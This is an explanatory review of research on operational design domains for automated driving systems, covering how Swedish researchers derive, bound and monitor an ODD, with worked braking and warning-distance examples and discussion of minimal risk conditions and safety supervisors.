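# Operational design domains in safety arguments for automated driving: the work of Martin Törngren, Magnus Gyllenhammar and colleagues

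## What an operational design domain is, and Törngren's part in the work

An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole task of driving a road vehicle for a sustained period. It steers, brakes and signals, and it decides things like how fast to go and when to change lane. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions its makers designed it for: certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. Since 2020 a group of researchers from vehicle companies, research institutes and universities in Sweden has studied how to write down an ODD so that it limits what the makers must prove about safety, and how to keep the vehicle inside it. Magnus Gyllenhammar of the Gothenburg company Zenseact is first author of most of their papers on the subject. Martin Törngren, a professor at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, supervised Gyllenhammar's doctorate and co-wrote several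 of the later papers, but not the one that set out the method.

### Why the makers need a bound

The maker of an ordinary car has to show that the brakes work when the driver presses the pedal, but the driver decides when to press it. When an ADS drives, it makes that decision, so driving safely has to be part of the system's function, as Warg (2020) writes in *ESPLANADE*, the public report of a Swedish research project. In *Complementary discussion*, a supplement to their 2025 review of safety methods, Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren write that one of the main difficulties is that the ADS is responsible for strategic decisions (the trip as a whole), tactical ones (speed, lane, when to overtake) and operational ones (steering and braking from moment to moment).

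Warg requires an automated driving system (ADS) to safely handle every traffic scenario possible within its intended use, including those that nobody identified beforehand. Car industry engineers usually list the situations in which a function will operate, ask what could go wrong in each, and derive safety requirements from the answers. Warg argues that this method does not suit an ADS, because there may be too many relevant situations for anyone to show that the list is complete. The way the ADS drives also changes which situations matter. For example, a vehicle that slows down before a blind corner gets into trouble there less often than one that does not.

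Other road users react to what an ADS does, so engineers have to gather evidence with the system in the loop. The evidence also has to represent every environment in the ODD. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) concludes that real-world driving alone cannot provide this evidence except for trivial ODDs.

The makers must produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren, 2025) takes this definition from a British defence standard. Because the definition refers to a given environment, the makers need to argue only that the system is safe in the environment they choose. Much of the evidence comes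 from verification and validation. Verification checks the system against its requirements, for example whether the car stops within the 40 metres that a requirement allows. Validation checks whether the requirements and the system suit the real world, where 40 metres may be too long.

Regulators now ask for the same kind of argument. On 24 June 2026 the vehicle-regulation forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first global rules for driverless systems. The safety case is central to these rules, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Makers must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), an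 analysis by the law firm Sidley, explains that the draft technical regulation of that spring also emphasised defining the ODD.

### What the domain bounds

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions for which a given driving automation system or feature is specifically designed. These conditions can concern weather, place, time of day, traffic or the road. Most of this literature takes the definition from J3016, a document in which the engineering society SAE International also sorts driving automation into levels. Guidance from the University of York on the safety of autonomous vehicles uses the same definition. *operational design domain*, an entry in ISO's vocabulary for transport systems, gives the example of a feature that drives only on fully access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction.

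The SAE levels define who is responsible for what. At level 3, the system drives, but a human must be ready to take over on request. At level 4, no human needs to be ready as long as the vehicle is inside its ODD. A level 5 system can drive everywhere, so its ODD is unlimited. The standard for describing an ODD (ISO, 2023) therefore covers mainly levels 3 and 4.

The Swedish project worked on level 4 and above. Warg quotes the SAE wording, under which the system drives "without any expectation that a user will respond to a request to intervene". DGITM's *ODD description elements* (2022) cites a similar rule in French traffic law, which requires a highly automated vehicle to cope with any traffic hazard or failure inside its domain without asking the human to take back control during a manoeuvre.

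A level 4 system may still ask the driver to take over, but its makers cannot rely on the driver's response in their safety argument. In the project's truck example, the driver takes the truck out of a terminal and onto the highway, then requests the ADS, which accepts once it has determined that it can drive. When the ADS detects that the ODD is about to end, because of an obstruction or a change in the weather, it starts negotiating to hand the driving back. If the driver does not respond, the truck slows to a standstill in its lane.

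Warg divides the safety of a level 4 vehicle into three problems: safe driving by the ADS, safe driving by the human, and safe transitions between them. Human driving differs from driving an ordinary car because the driver may mistakenly rely on an ADS that is switched off. During a transition, there may be a mismatch between driver and system over who is driving, one of them may have to take control while unprepared, or the handover may take so long that it impairs the driving. An ODD limits how much the makers must show about the ADS's own driving, but they must still deal with all of these other hazards.

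### Why the vehicle has to stay inside

If the makers of a car exclude icy roads from its ODD, they no longer have to show that the ADS can stop safely on ice, but they do have to show that it will not drive on ice. The exclusion gains them very little if the sensors cannot distinguish ice from wet tarmac.

Gyllenhammar, Johansson and colleagues (2020) write in *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* that the operational design domain (ODD) can restrict where the automated driving system (ADS) is valid, which limits what the safety case and the verification must cover. To complete the safety case, however, the makers must ensure that the ADS will not leave its ODD. According to the York guidance, they have to demonstrate that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, that it detects when those conditions no longer hold, and that it then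 reaches a safe state, either by returning control to a human or by other means, such as stopping. If they cannot demonstrate enough safety within the conditions, they may have to restrict them further. The vehicle then reaches the limits of its ODD more often, as a car restricted to fair weather does whenever it rains.

The overall accident rate of a vehicle under automated control is the rate inside the ODD multiplied by the share of time it spends there, plus the rate outside multiplied by the share of time outside. Tests within the ODD let engineers estimate only the inside rate. If, for example, a vehicle spent 1% of its time outside and had a hundred times the accident rate there, its overall rate would be 0.99 + 1 = 1.99 times the inside rate, about double the rate estimated from the tests. Since nobody has good evidence about the outside rate, makers do best to keep the time outside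 very short.

The Swedish group's position on keeping a vehicle inside its operational design domain (ODD) has softened a little. The 2020 paper refers to ensuring that the automated driving system will not exit the ODD. In *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021) likewise make the narrower safety case depend on strategies for remaining in the ODD throughout operation. By 2025, Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren accept that a vehicle will sometimes be outside the ODD despite those strategies. They call this a residual risk that will always be present but should shrink as evidence accumulates. The later view seems more defensible, but it requires someone to estimate that risk instead of treating staying inside the ODD as a yes-or-no condition.

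### Faults and inadequate functions

Two ISO standards cover different ways a vehicle's electronics and software can make it dangerous. ISO 26262, on functional safety, addresses harm from faults. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), addresses harm from a function that is inadequate even when nothing has broken.

The same collision can be a functional safety problem or a SOTIF problem, depending on its cause. If a corroded connector cuts the signal from a car's radar and the car fails to brake for a stationary lorry, the problem is one of functional safety. It is a SOTIF problem if every part works but low sun dazzles the camera, the software does not recognise the lorry, and the car fails to brake. In that case the system worked as designed, but the design was not good enough for the conditions.

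An ODD helps mostly with the second kind of accident. The makers can exclude low sun from the ODD if the vehicle can reliably detect it or predict it from the time and a map. Corroded connectors also fail in fine weather, so the makers can hardly exclude them and must instead add a second source of information or a monitor that detects the missing signal.

BMW's engineers drew much the same distinction in the safety work for the company's first level 3 system. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) lists hardware and software faults separately from performance limitations. The Swedish papers use the terms less strictly. In Warg's report, functional safety covers whether a vehicle safely does what the driver has been promised, which is broad enough to include the ADS's own driving. The 2025 safety argument cites both ISO standards and aims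 to satisfy the concerns of both by setting numerical limits on accidents for the vehicle as a whole, whether they result from faults or from performance limitations.

### Who wrote what

The ODD method came out of ESPLANADE, a project that Warg coordinated and whose final report he wrote. It ran from January 2017 to March 2020 with eleven partners, including Volvo Cars, the research institute RISE, KTH, and Zenuity, where Gyllenhammar then worked. The partners wanted to develop methods for showing that a self-driving car is safe, rather than the car itself, and they produced 18 scientific papers. They began with five research areas, including the relation between driver and vehicle, risk assessment, and sensors that only partly back each other up. The ODD was not one of the five, but Warg notes that further questions emerged during the project.

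The 2020 ODD paper has nine authors. Gyllenhammar is the first, and the others, in alphabetical order, are DeJiu Chen, Hans-Martin Heyn, Rolf Johansson, Martin Sanfridson, Jan Söderberg, Anders Thorsén, Stig Ursing and Warg. Törngren is not among them, but his research group is closely connected to the method. His KTH profile page, *Martin Törngren*, lists Chen and Sanfridson among his former doctoral students, and Chen was KTH's contact in the project.

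Warg's June 2020 report lists Törngren as one of eight authors on a then-unpublished draft. The draft's tentative title referred to a "frequency-based" ODD and to the minimal risk condition, the stable state, usually a stop, to which an ADS brings the vehicle when a trip cannot or should not continue. The 2021 paper on the minimal risk condition has six authors, all of whom were also listed on the draft; Törngren and Sanfridson are missing. The overlap in authors and subject suggests that the draft became the 2021 paper but does not establish it, and it does not show what Törngren contributed to either.

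The records differ slightly on who wrote a 2020 SAE paper on defining the fundamental actions of an automated vehicle. KTH's *Publications by Martin Törngren* and *Publications by Magnus Gyllenhammar* both list Gyllenhammar, Carl Zandén and Törngren, while Warg's report credits only Gyllenhammar and Zandén.

From 2022 Törngren's part is much clearer. He co-wrote that year's paper on precautionary safety, which means limiting speed and other driving decisions in advance so that predicted accidents stay within set frequencies. In 2025 he, Gyllenhammar and Gabriel Rodrigues de Campos of Zenseact published a long review of methods for providing safety evidence, as well as the safety argument already mentioned. That argument uses the 2020 paper's strategies for avoiding ODD exits and adapts its way of matching an ODD to an intended use. Törngren also co-wrote the group's newest journal article,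 *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues, 2026), which generalises the precautionary approach.

Törngren, a professor at KTH since 2002, supervised Gyllenhammar's thesis with Jonas Fredriksson of Chalmers University of Technology. WASP, the Swedish research programme that partly funded the work, lists Campos as a third supervisor in its announcement, *PhD Defense* (2025). Gyllenhammar defended the thesis on 12 March 2025, with Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University as the opponent, the outside expert who questions the candidate.

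In *Efficient Strategies for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, Gyllenhammar (2025) reviews existing methods for predicting, before deployment, whether an ADS will be safe. He also looks for ways to make both the safety requirements and the verification and validation complete, and extends precautionary safety so that the requirements constrain the vehicle's decisions on the road. The ODD is part of the work on completeness. Its purpose is to have engineers specify and test for the same conditions in which the vehicle will later drive. For the requirements themselves, he instead sets limits on how often accidents of each severity may happen, so that engineers don't have to list every hazard. He presents the ODD as one possible way of closing the gap in verification and validation, and leaves several questions about the wider approach open.

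## Deriving the operating conditions from a use case

In 2020 Gyllenhammar and colleagues proposed a way to write an ODD that starts from the service the vehicle should provide. A use case describes that service and where it takes place. From it engineers derive the operating conditions, which are the separate properties of the road, the weather, the vehicle or its user that the ODD has to bound. As Warg summarises it, the method comes down to six steps:

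1. Choose a use case.
2. List its operating conditions.
3. Model the use case and quantify those conditions, using data that represent it.
4. Write an ODD that contains all the conditions in the model.
5. Derive safety requirements for that ODD from the goals set in the risk assessment.
6. Build the ADS and verify it against the requirements.

Starting from a use case ties the ODD to real places. A manufacturer that starts from what its sensors do well might define an ODD of dry roads, daylight and perfect lane markings, then find that no commuter's route meets these conditions for a whole trip.

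The project's use cases for cars cover settings such as controlled-access highways, city streets and car parks. Each use case describes the environment and the state of everyone involved just before the events of interest, and it covers every scenario that could follow from those conditions. Engineers therefore don't have to list the scenarios one by one.

Companies do not always work in this order. Hans-Martin Heyn, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, later led an interview study with 13 people who work on automated driving, most of them at suppliers and car makers. *Setting AI in context* (Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues, 2022) found no agreed process. One interviewee started from the use case, identified the circumstances in which it occurs, and derived the ODD from them. Another started with an ODD, kept only the use cases that fitted it, and then went "back and forth", widening the ODD as the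 team learned what the system could do. Some iteration seems unavoidable, since a maker can hardly know how wide an ODD its system can handle before building anything.

### Internal and external conditions

Warg divides the operating conditions into internal and external ones. Internal conditions concern the ADS and its user. The use case sets some of them directly, such as the speed range. Others, such as how long users need to take back control, depend on how the user and the system interact. Engineers can estimate this time by profiling users and collecting statistics on how they use the feature. External conditions concern the vehicle's surroundings, such as rain, road layout and other traffic. Manufacturers do not choose these conditions, so they generally have to model and estimate them.

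The scheme adapts a framework that Simon Ulbrich and colleagues published in 2015 to define the terms scene, situation and scenario for automated driving. Ulbrich's framework suits testing and validation. The Swedish group changed some of the categories because it wanted to model conditions and write requirements. The modified version puts the speed limit under "functional range" and the time to take back control under "fallback ready user".

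Heyn's interviews support having a category for internal conditions. Most interviewees thought the SAE definition of an ODD was incomplete, mainly because it leaves out the vehicle's internal state, such as what its sensors can do. They also wanted the ODD to cover the driver's behaviour, such as whether the system may operate with a drunk or distracted driver.

### A traffic-jam feature limited to 60 km/h

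This example uses made-up numbers. Suppose a maker wants to sell a level 4 feature that drives a car through traffic jams on a city's ring motorway at up to 60 km/h. Warg mentions the same speed limit, as does Shakeri (2024) in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*. The engineers collect a year of data on the motorway and write an ODD with six conditions.

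| Operating condition | Category | Bound | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car | Internal | At most 60 km/h | The use case |
| Time the user needs to take back control | Internal | At most 15 seconds | User trials and usage statistics |
| Road | External | Motorway with a central barrier and no pedestrians | Maps and road authority records |
| Rain | External | At most 4 mm an hour | Weather stations along the route |
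| Visibility | External | At least 150 metres | Weather stations and camera recordings |
| Gap left by a car that cuts in | External | At least 5 metres | Recordings from cars on the route |

The 15 seconds determine how early the car prompts the user to take over. Because the feature is level 4, the car must still handle the situation if the user never responds.

The engineers can now derive requirements. At 60 km/h the car covers 16.7 metres a second. Suppose it takes half a second to react and can brake at 5 m/s² on the wettest road the ODD allows. It travels 8.3 metres before it reacts and 16.7² / (2 × 5) = 27.8 metres while braking, so it stops in about 36 metres. The sensors therefore have to detect a stationary car at least 36 metres away in rain of up to 4 mm an hour, and the engineers can test whether they do.

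Next, the maker wants to offer the feature on a coastal motorway, where rain reaches 9 mm an hour during traffic jams. The ODD does not contain this use case, and the maker can fix the mismatch in two ways.

The operational design domain (ODD) can be widened to include rain of up to 9 mm an hour. If the car can brake at only 4 m/s² in such rain, it needs 43 metres to stop. The engineers then have to tighten the requirement, perhaps improve the sensors, and test again in heavier rain.

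Alternatively, the maker can restrict the service so that customers on the coast can use the feature only when the rain stays below 4 mm an hour. The 36-metre requirement then stays the same, but the car has to measure or predict the rain well enough to hand over or stop in time.

### One ODD for several use cases

Gyllenhammar and colleagues keep the ODD separate from the use case because the ODD describes the limits of the system, and the same system may be able to provide several services. If a motorway in another city stays within all six bounds, the maker can offer the feature there as well as on the ring motorway, under the same requirements. They also suggest writing the ODD under the same categories as the use case, so that engineers can compare them condition by condition.

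HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance Framework* (2023) proposes a similar separation. It calls the place of deployment the "target operational domain". The specific routes or area should be specified because parts of the safety case depend on the location. The ODD may be specific to those routes or generic enough for one system to fit several places.

The separation should also help makers who update their software often. If a new release can handle 9 mm of rain an hour, the maker widens the ODD to include the coastal motorway. The ring motorway stays inside because the new ODD contains the old one. Gyllenhammar and colleagues describe this as continuous delivery of the feature.

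Widening an ODD still takes a lot of work. In the supplement to their 2025 review, Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren note that makers who change the ODD must also update the vehicle's minimal risk conditions and the restricted domains in which it may drive with degraded equipment. They expect that engineers could not fully automate this analysis and that it might hold back frequent releases. *ODD Change Management*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, reports no established method for modelling and documenting ODDs that suits safety engineering, and no guidance on how detailed an ODD should be. The case for continuous delivery is plausible, but it depends on makers finding a way to redo the safety work with little effort.

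### Bounding how often a condition occurs

All the bounds in the table are yes-or-no limits, which work well for things like road type but badly for events that neither the maker nor the car controls. Another driver can cut in three metres ahead, and an animal can run onto almost any motorway. If the ODD excludes such events, the car is outside its ODD as soon as one happens, when it may be too late to respond. If the ODD includes them without saying how rare they are, the engineers may have to design the car as if an animal could run out at any moment, which would make it drive very slowly.

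A frequency-based bound limits how often a condition occurs, for example to one animal on the road ahead per 10,000 hours of driving. The rate of accidents from an event equals the rate of the event multiplied by the probability that the car fails to cope with it. Suppose the maker accepts one collision with an animal per 10 million hours. With one animal per 10,000 hours, the car may fail in at most one encounter in 1,000. On a forest road with ten times as many animals, it may fail in at most one in 10,000. An ODD that merely permits animals does not distinguish between the two roads, so engineers cannot derive either requirement from it.

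One of Heyn's interviewees made a similar proposal, to decide the ODD using the exposure to hazardous circumstances from the risk assessment. Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren also rely on frequencies in their 2025 safety argument. Their ADS combines a situation awareness model, which is a running estimate of its surroundings and its own capabilities, with exposure models of how often events happen. They match these models to the ODD much as the 2020 method matches an ODD to a use case. Engineers choose the data and assumptions behind the models from within the ODD, validate the models against it, and keep collecting fleet data to confirm or reject them.

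Frequency-based bounds cannot replace yes-or-no limits, because one car's encounter with one animal does not show whether the bound still holds. The manufacturer needs many hours of records to determine that. In contrast, a car can detect heavy rain and stop immediately.

The frequencies may also depend on how the ADS drives. For example, a car that leaves a long gap in a traffic jam may lead more drivers to cut in. The three authors acknowledge this problem in the supplement to their review, where they write that it is unclear how well precautionary safety, which relies on event frequencies, could work for a particular release without considerable data from that release.

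### Whether the list is complete

Engineers cannot set bounds on a condition they have not thought of. According to Warg, they can argue that the model of the use case is "adequately complete" if it is based on a representative set of data. This is better than a list made from memory, because a year of motorway recordings will probably contain a few things that no one in a meeting would have suggested, such as a mattress in the middle lane.

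However, the recordings contain only what the instruments can measure, and a year may be too short to capture the rarest conditions. If an event never occurs in *T* hours of data, engineers can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3/*T* per hour, assuming such events happen independently and at a constant rate. After 10,000 hours without a flooded lane, they can rule out only rates above roughly one in 3,300 hours, so a fleet that drives 10,000 hours a day could still encounter a flooded lane about three times a day.

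Shakeri describes a "permissive assumption", under which a system may operate at any value of an attribute that its specification leaves out. The ODD in the table does not mention smoke, so under this assumption the car may drive through it, though the visibility bound would still exclude thick smoke. Bounding effects on the car, such as reduced visibility or braking, seems safer than bounding only their causes, because it also covers causes that nobody listed.

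Makers could instead treat everything unlisted as outside the ODD, but then the car would have to detect when something unlisted is ahead. Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren think a concrete ODD could support out-of-distribution detection, in which software flags inputs unlike those it was trained on. They also expect such detection to be hard to make reliable enough.

According to the University of York guidance, no existing scheme for describing an ODD is meant to guarantee completeness, and makers have to judge case by case whether a description is sufficient. The guidance suggests starting with coarse categories that cover the whole environment, then adding detail to each one and checking whether that detail affects the vehicle. The category "precipitation", for example, covers hail even if the engineers were thinking only of rain.

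By 2025 the Swedish group's answer had become more modest. Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren propose relying on exposure models, for which engineers can collect data independently of how they build the ADS, and analysing crash statistics. They expect this to give a good bound on the probability of rare events missing from the data, but accept a residual risk because some rare events have yet to happen. Crash records cover far more driving than any one maker's tests, but they mostly show what goes wrong for human drivers. An ADS's camera, for example, may be confused by a reflection that no human would notice.

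Heyn's interviewees were still struggling with the problem two years after the 2020 paper. They knew of no standard way to tell whether an ODD is complete. Companies often failed to label their assumptions, so developers could not tell them from facts. Some terms, such as "good weather conditions", were too vague to compare. Developers who did not know the right conditions tended to start with an overly strict ODD and widen it in small steps, which slowed development. The study is small and draws mainly on one supplier, but these complaints concern the steps that the 2020 method leaves to the engineers' judgement.

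### Other ways to specify an ODD

All 13 interviewees named the lack of a standard as a major obstacle. The following year ISO published one, ISO 34503, which specifies a hierarchical taxonomy of operating conditions and a format for defining an ODD with it (ISO, 2023). The taxonomy includes illumination, connectivity and other traffic, and it helps engineers link an ODD to test scenarios. With the standard, a supplier and a car maker can describe rain in the same terms, but they still have to decide how much rain to allow. The standard also does not specify how to test the attributes of an ODD or monitor them on the road.

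Shakeri argues that the ISO taxonomy classifies the operational domain, meaning all the surroundings in which vehicles drive, rather than ODDs. An ODD belongs to one particular system and changes when the system's makers change its sensors. He models the operational domain as every possible combination of the values of a set of attributes. For example, three types of road, each with or without pedestrians, give six combinations. An ODD specification is a list of statements about the attributes, and the ODD is the set of combinations that satisfy them all. The statements "the road is a motorway" and "there are no pedestrians" leave one of the six combinations. To monitor the ODD, the car checks whether the combination it currently measures satisfies the statements.

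Shakeri's notation includes "and" and "not", so engineers can exclude a combination of conditions, which they cannot do with a table of separate bounds. For example, if rain and darkness are each harmless but together blind a camera, engineers can exclude only the combination by writing "not (dark and more than 2 mm of rain an hour)". He leaves measurement error to later work, although a measurement of 3.8 mm of rain, give or take 0.5 mm, does not establish whether a car is within a 4 mm limit. The time a user needs to take back control also has no obvious place in his scheme, because he defines the operational domain as physical surroundings. It fits more naturally in the Swedish category of internal conditions.

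Shakeri's scheme has no use case and the 2020 method does not define the wider operational domain, but the two combine well, with the use case inside the ODD and the ODD inside the operational domain. Fraunhofer's *Railway AI Systems*, which presents a software tool for managing ODDs, recommends similar views of what is possible, expected and currently supported. The tool can compare an ODD with the labels in training data and show any overlaps and gaps.

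Engineers working on a driverless train in Germany looked for evidence of completeness in the development process. *Approach for Argumenting Safety on Basis of an Operational Design Domain* (Weiss, Zeller and colleagues, 2024) describes how to define an ODD and maintain it during development while gathering evidence that it is sufficiently complete and consistent. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes this evidence as varied and process-based. Such evidence could strengthen the Swedish argument from representative data by showing that a team looked carefully, but a careful team can still miss something. The train project also could not demonstrate that its obstacle detection was reliable in corner cases. According to Zeller and Schnitzer, engineers would first need methods for finding the corner cases of a defined ODD.

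## Keeping the vehicle inside its domain

After writing an ODD, engineers need a way to keep the vehicle within each of its limits. Gyllenhammar and colleagues presented four generic strategies in the 2020 paper, which Törngren did not co-write. As Warg summarises them, the makers can guarantee a condition through the design of the feature, check it before the ADS accepts the trip, define it statically, or have the vehicle measure it while driving. Warg describes the strategies only briefly, but how each one works largely determines what evidence it needs and how it can fail.

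### Four strategies

Guaranteeing a condition by design suits things the ADS controls, such as its speed. A triggering condition is a check that determines when the ADS must act to avoid or end an ODD exit. The car doesn't need one for speed if its software never requests more than 60 km/h. The makers still have to show that the limit holds downhill and when a speed sensor drifts. A car with oversized tyres may also measure 59 km/h while driving at 62.

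A check before the trip suits conditions that are unlikely to change during it. The ADS might stay off if a sensor is dirty or heavy rain is forecast. The makers need evidence that the check is accurate and that its result stays valid for the whole trip. The second is harder to show, because a forecast that was right at departure may be wrong forty minutes later.

Static definition suits features that stay in one place, such as the type of road or a central barrier. The obvious way to implement it is with a map of approved roads. The evidence then consists of road surveys, tests of how accurately the car measures its position, and records of how quickly it receives map updates. This strategy fails when a road crew removes a barrier after the survey, or when the car's positioning system wrongly places it on the motorway while it is driving on a parallel service road.

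The car has to measure weather and most other changeable conditions as it drives. This method needs the most evidence, because the makers must show that the sensors recognise each condition close to its limit, and early enough for the car to act, in every combination of light and weather that the ODD allows. If a sensor misses heavy rain, the car will keep driving outside its ODD. Making the sensor more sensitive helps prevent this, but the car will then sometimes stop because of spray from a passing truck.

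The six conditions of the traffic-jam feature could be assigned as follows.

| Operating condition | Strategy | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of at most 60 km/h | Guarantee by design | The software never requests a higher speed |
| At most 15 seconds for the user to take back control | Guarantee by design | The car waits 15 seconds, then starts to stop |
| Motorway with a central barrier and no pedestrians | Static definition, plus measurement for pedestrians | A map lists approved stretches and cameras look for people |
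| Rain of at most 4 mm an hour | Check before the trip, then measurement | The car reads the forecast, then uses a rain sensor |
| Visibility of at least 150 metres | Check before the trip, then measurement | The car reads weather reports, then uses its cameras |
| Gap of at least 5 metres when a car cuts in | None of the four is enough | The maker limits how often shorter gaps occur by choosing the roads |

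The car cannot make anyone react within 15 seconds, but it can stop waiting for a reaction once that time has passed. Mapping a road as a motorway does not keep people off it, since a stranded driver may get out and walk.

No triggering condition can warn the car of a cut-in early enough, so the gap needs a frequency-based bound instead.

### Handing over or stopping

When a triggering condition occurs, the ADS can hand over to a user who is ready to drive or bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition (MRC). The ESPLANADE truck tries the handover first and stops in its lane only if the user does not take over. To start the handover in time, its ADS constantly checks that the truck is in its ODD and will stay there, and it also acts if the planned route is about to leave the ODD.

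The user can also ask for control at any time, which requires the same negotiation with the ADS. Suppose a driver rests a hand on the wheel while reaching for a drink, and the ADS treats this as acceptance and gives up control, leaving nobody driving. To find such weaknesses, Warg's project proposed that engineers write out every step of the exchange between user and ADS, including its timing. They would then trace what happens if a step fails, look for the component faults and human errors that could cause the failure, and redesign the interface if too much risk remains.

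The definition of an MRC does not specify where the vehicle should stop. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which summarises a proposal for UN guidance, regulators expect a full stop with the parking brake on, but how the vehicle gets there can vary with the situation and the system's capabilities. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated driving, adds that the form of the MRC depends heavily on the ODD and on why the vehicle had to stop. Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, warn that stopping can be very risky in the left lane of a highway or in a tunnel. Stopping in its lane, as the truck does, is therefore a last resort.

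### How much warning the car needs

Suppose a car approaches the edge of its ODD at a speed *v*, waits a time *t* for a user who never responds, and then brakes at a constant rate *a*. To stop before the edge, it needs a warning distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / (2*a*).

If a car waits 10 seconds and then brakes gently at 2 m/s², on a flat road and with no delay in detecting the edge, it needs 236 metres to stop from 60 km/h (16.7 metres a second). It covers 167 metres while waiting and 69 metres while braking. From 120 km/h it needs 611 metres, 333 while waiting and 278 while braking. If it waits the full 15 seconds that the ring-motorway ODD allows, the distance from 60 km/h grows to 319 metres.

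These distances are easy to provide when the edge is the end of an approved road, because the map shows it long before the car arrives. They are much harder to provide with sensors alone. The ring-motorway ODD allows visibility as low as 150 metres, so in fog the cameras could not detect an obstruction 236 metres ahead. Braking as soon as the car asks the user to take over would cut the distance to 69 metres, but the car would then stop after about eight seconds, before many users had responded, and every false alarm would leave it stationary in traffic.

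Information from outside the car can also provide the distance. A report for CEDR, the organisation of European road directors, covers bad weather, road works, traffic jams and tunnels. In most of its scenarios, the ADS receives information about conditions further down the road, so it can hand over in time or avoid having to. This depends on someone reporting the condition, and a lane closure set up ten minutes ago may not be in any database.

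Rain can also start directly above the car, leaving no edge ahead to measure a distance to, so the safety margin must be based on time. At 60 km/h, the car waits 10 seconds and takes 8.3 seconds to brake. If rain can intensify by 2 mm an hour every minute, it can rise by 0.6 mm an hour in those 18.3 seconds, so the car must react at 3.4 mm an hour to stop before the limit of 4 mm an hour. If the rain sensor may also read 0.5 mm an hour too low, the car must react at 2.9 mm an hour. Customers therefore lose the feature at 2.9 mm an hour, even though the makers have to prove it safe up to 4 mm an hour.

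### When the vehicle itself is degraded

All of this assumes that the car's equipment works. In 2021 Gyllenhammar and colleagues, again without Törngren, discussed using the minimal risk condition (MRC) to keep the vehicle within its ODD, and argued that hierarchies of MRCs are needed to handle diverse degradations. A writer for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, who considers the term ambiguous, recalled in 2022 having proposed a hierarchy of such conditions years earlier.

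A car on a motorway might have three minimal risk conditions (MRCs), in order of preference: parked off the motorway after the next exit, stopped on the hard shoulder, or stopped in its lane. If its side-facing sensors fail, it cannot check whether the next lane is free, so it may have to stop where it is. If the maker had defined only parking off the motorway as an MRC, the car would have no safe response to this fault. But if stopping in the lane were the only MRC, a car with a minor fault would expose its passengers to fast traffic unnecessarily.

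A degraded car can often keep driving. In the supplement to the 2025 review, which Törngren co-wrote, Gyllenhammar and colleagues describe restricted operational domains (RODs) as a way to make a degraded system considerably more useful. For example, a car that has lost one radar might continue at up to 40 km/h in dry weather. They also warn that the number of parameters makes RODs difficult to apply to a complex ADS. Ten components that can each work or fail already give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and engineers would have to group these to analyse them all.

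An automated vehicle also needs a way to detect that its driving system is degraded. In a 2018 paper, Törngren and colleagues at KTH propose dividing the driving intelligence into two channels. The nominal channel does all the normal driving, with complex software that probably includes machine learning. The supervisor channel is simpler, has its own sensors and can perform only the manoeuvres needed to reach an MRC, such as making an emergency stop or moving to the side of the road. It plans these manoeuvres continuously so that it is always ready to take over.

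Törngren and colleagues define two kinds of safety constraints that the supervisor uses to decide when to take over. Internal constraints concern the state of the nominal channel and the vehicle. For example, the supervisor might compare the path that the nominal channel planned with the path the car follows. External constraints concern the traffic situation. The supervisor estimates the risk over the next few seconds and compares it with a maximum. If the risk is too high because another driver has swerved, the nominal channel should respond first, and the supervisor takes over only if it does not.

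The nominal channel should also handle an approaching ODD exit, with the supervisor as a backup if a fault stops the nominal channel from reacting. It is less clear that the supervisor would help if the nominal channel works as designed but does not recognise the exit. Törngren and colleagues leave the division of responsibility for such performance limitations to further investigation. A simpler, more cautious perception system might catch some of what the nominal channel misses, but it could also make the vehicle brake for things that are not there. Törngren and colleagues call their work a position paper and problem formulation, and had not yet built or evaluated the design.

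They also point out that the ODD can simplify the supervisor's task. In a well-controlled ODD, many dangerous traffic events become unlikely or disappear, so engineers have fewer safety constraints to define. The two approaches therefore depend on each other, because the supervisor helps keep a faulty car safe and the ODD limits what the supervisor must recognise.

### Exits that the car does not foresee

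Triggering conditions will sometimes fail to predict an exit, which is the source of the residual risk accepted in the 2025 safety argument. In such cases, Gyllenhammar and colleagues require the ADS to identify the exit quickly and respond. But in the supplement to their review, they acknowledge that the ADS may detect some changes in conditions too late to avoid an accident.

A made-up example shows why detection matters. Suppose a car leaves its ODD without warning once in 1,000 hours. It detects 98% of these exits and ends each after 20 seconds, while an undetected exit lasts half an hour. On average, detected exits then contribute 0.98 × 20 = 19.6 seconds outside the ODD per 1,000 hours, and undetected exits contribute 0.02 × 1,800 = 36 seconds. Halving the share of missed exits would cut this total by about 18 seconds, compared with about 10 seconds from halving the response time.

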